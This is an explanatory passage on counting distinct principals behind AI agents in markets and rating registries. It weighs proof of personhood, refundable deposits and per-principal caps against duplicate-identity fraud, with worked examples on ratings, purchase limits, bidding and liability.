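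**Ratings** are slightly different because a buyer wants independent evidence. One principal can have many agents without harm if the registry combines their ratings, but ratings from separate principals may still not be independent. Suppose 200 restaurants each ask an agent to rate a translation service, and all 200 agents run models that miss the same kind of error. The buyer then has much less evidence than 200 independent ratings would provide, even though nobody has cheated.

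With **per-customer limits**, a shop should add up everything one principal buys. The café owner can send ten agents to buy discounted grinders, as long as she gets only two in total. The shop also has to decide whether she and her company are one customer or two, and no technical check can settle that.

For **competition between bidders**, the hospital needs to count independent decisions about price. Several agents from one company are harmful if they pose as rivals, but not if they prepare a single bid or the hospital knows that their bids have a common owner. Counting owners can still give too high a number, because two separate cleaning companies might hire the same bidding service. If the service's agent sees both companies' prices, their two bids may reflect only one decision.

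For **liability**, a large number of agents is harmless if their principal answers for all of them and can afford to pay. Suppose a company with $100,000 in assets lets each of its 1,000 agents spend up to $10,000. Every agent has an identifiable principal, but together they can run up debts of $10 million. A supplier would need to know the combined limit, since no individual limit looks excessive. An investigator may still need to identify the particular instance to find out what went wrong.

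### Checking that principals are different people

In most of these cases, the number of principals is the useful count. Proof of personhood checks that each credential belongs to a different living human, ideally without revealing who that is. An agent cannot pass this check, but its principal can pass it once and connect any number of agents.

Moltbook links agents to X accounts, which is a very weak check on uniqueness because one person can have several accounts. Experian's Agent Trust and the Chinese national system, both from 2026, start with stronger checks.

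A shop can't count people just because every agent has a verified person behind it. The Chinese system hides owners' reference numbers from shops, so a reseller with 300 agents could look like 300 customers. The State Information Center, which holds the numbers, could enforce the shop's limit per person, or it could give the shop a code that is the same for all of one person's agents but different at every other shop. The code seems feasible because the ministry's numbers already work this way.

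People can also rent out their identities. If the shop takes $40 off each grinder and allows two per person, a reseller who wants 300 grinders needs 150 people. The reseller profits if they accept less than $80 each on average. Proof of personhood therefore makes extra identities more expensive but not impossible to get.

It also doesn't help the hospital much. One person can legally own three companies, so the hospital needs to know who owns the bidders, not just that a human is behind each one.

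### Deposits and caps

Requiring a deposit for each identity makes duplicates cost something, but does not reveal them. This works like one of Douceur's tests, with money as the resource. Because the money stays locked up, an attacker cannot use the same $100 for two identities at once. But someone with 1,000 times as much to spare as the poorest honest participant can still have 1,000 identities.

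A refundable deposit may cost the attacker very little. A thousand deposits of $100 tie up $100,000, which at 3 percent interest costs $3,000 a year, or $3 per identity. The attacker loses the deposits only if someone detects the fraud. Deposits are therefore a poor way to protect votes, and they also give richer people more influence over the result. They are better suited to transactions in which a victim can prove a loss.

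Xiong and colleagues recommend making ratings more expensive to influence as the value at stake rises. A reviewer could put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the review, or ratings could carry more weight if the reviewer had paid for more services. Weighting by payments makes some sense for ratings, because a regular customer probably knows more than someone who bought once, but it would be hard to justify for votes.

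They also recommend capping influence per principal instead of per account. Suppose an agent has 40 honest ratings that average 60, and an attacker uses 1,000 accounts to rate it 100. The average rises to 98. If the registry counts all the attacker's accounts as one reviewer, the average rises only to 61. If the attacker recruits ten people who each count separately and rate the agent 100, the average rises to 68.

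The cap is the best of these remedies for ratings and purchase limits because it lets honest principals run as many agents as they like. But it works only if the registry can identify the principals. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping accounts by a verified identity or a shared source of funds, but grouping by funds can wrongly link strangers who use the same cryptocurrency exchange. They have not built or tested the cap.

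Grouping agents by the account that holds them would cause similar errors. Among agents registered under ERC-8004, 1 percent of accounts hold 58.5 percent of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9 percent on Base. Some of these accounts belong to platforms. One contract on Base, UniAgent, holds 1,243 identities that link agents to assets, and another, Olas, holds 605 that correspond to separate services. A cap per account could treat everyone who relies on such a platform as one participant.

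A registry that cannot identify principals could still let unverified agents register and trade, but exclude the ratings they give from the main score. A thousand unverified accounts would then have no more influence than one, though honest newcomers would also have less influence until they verified themselves.
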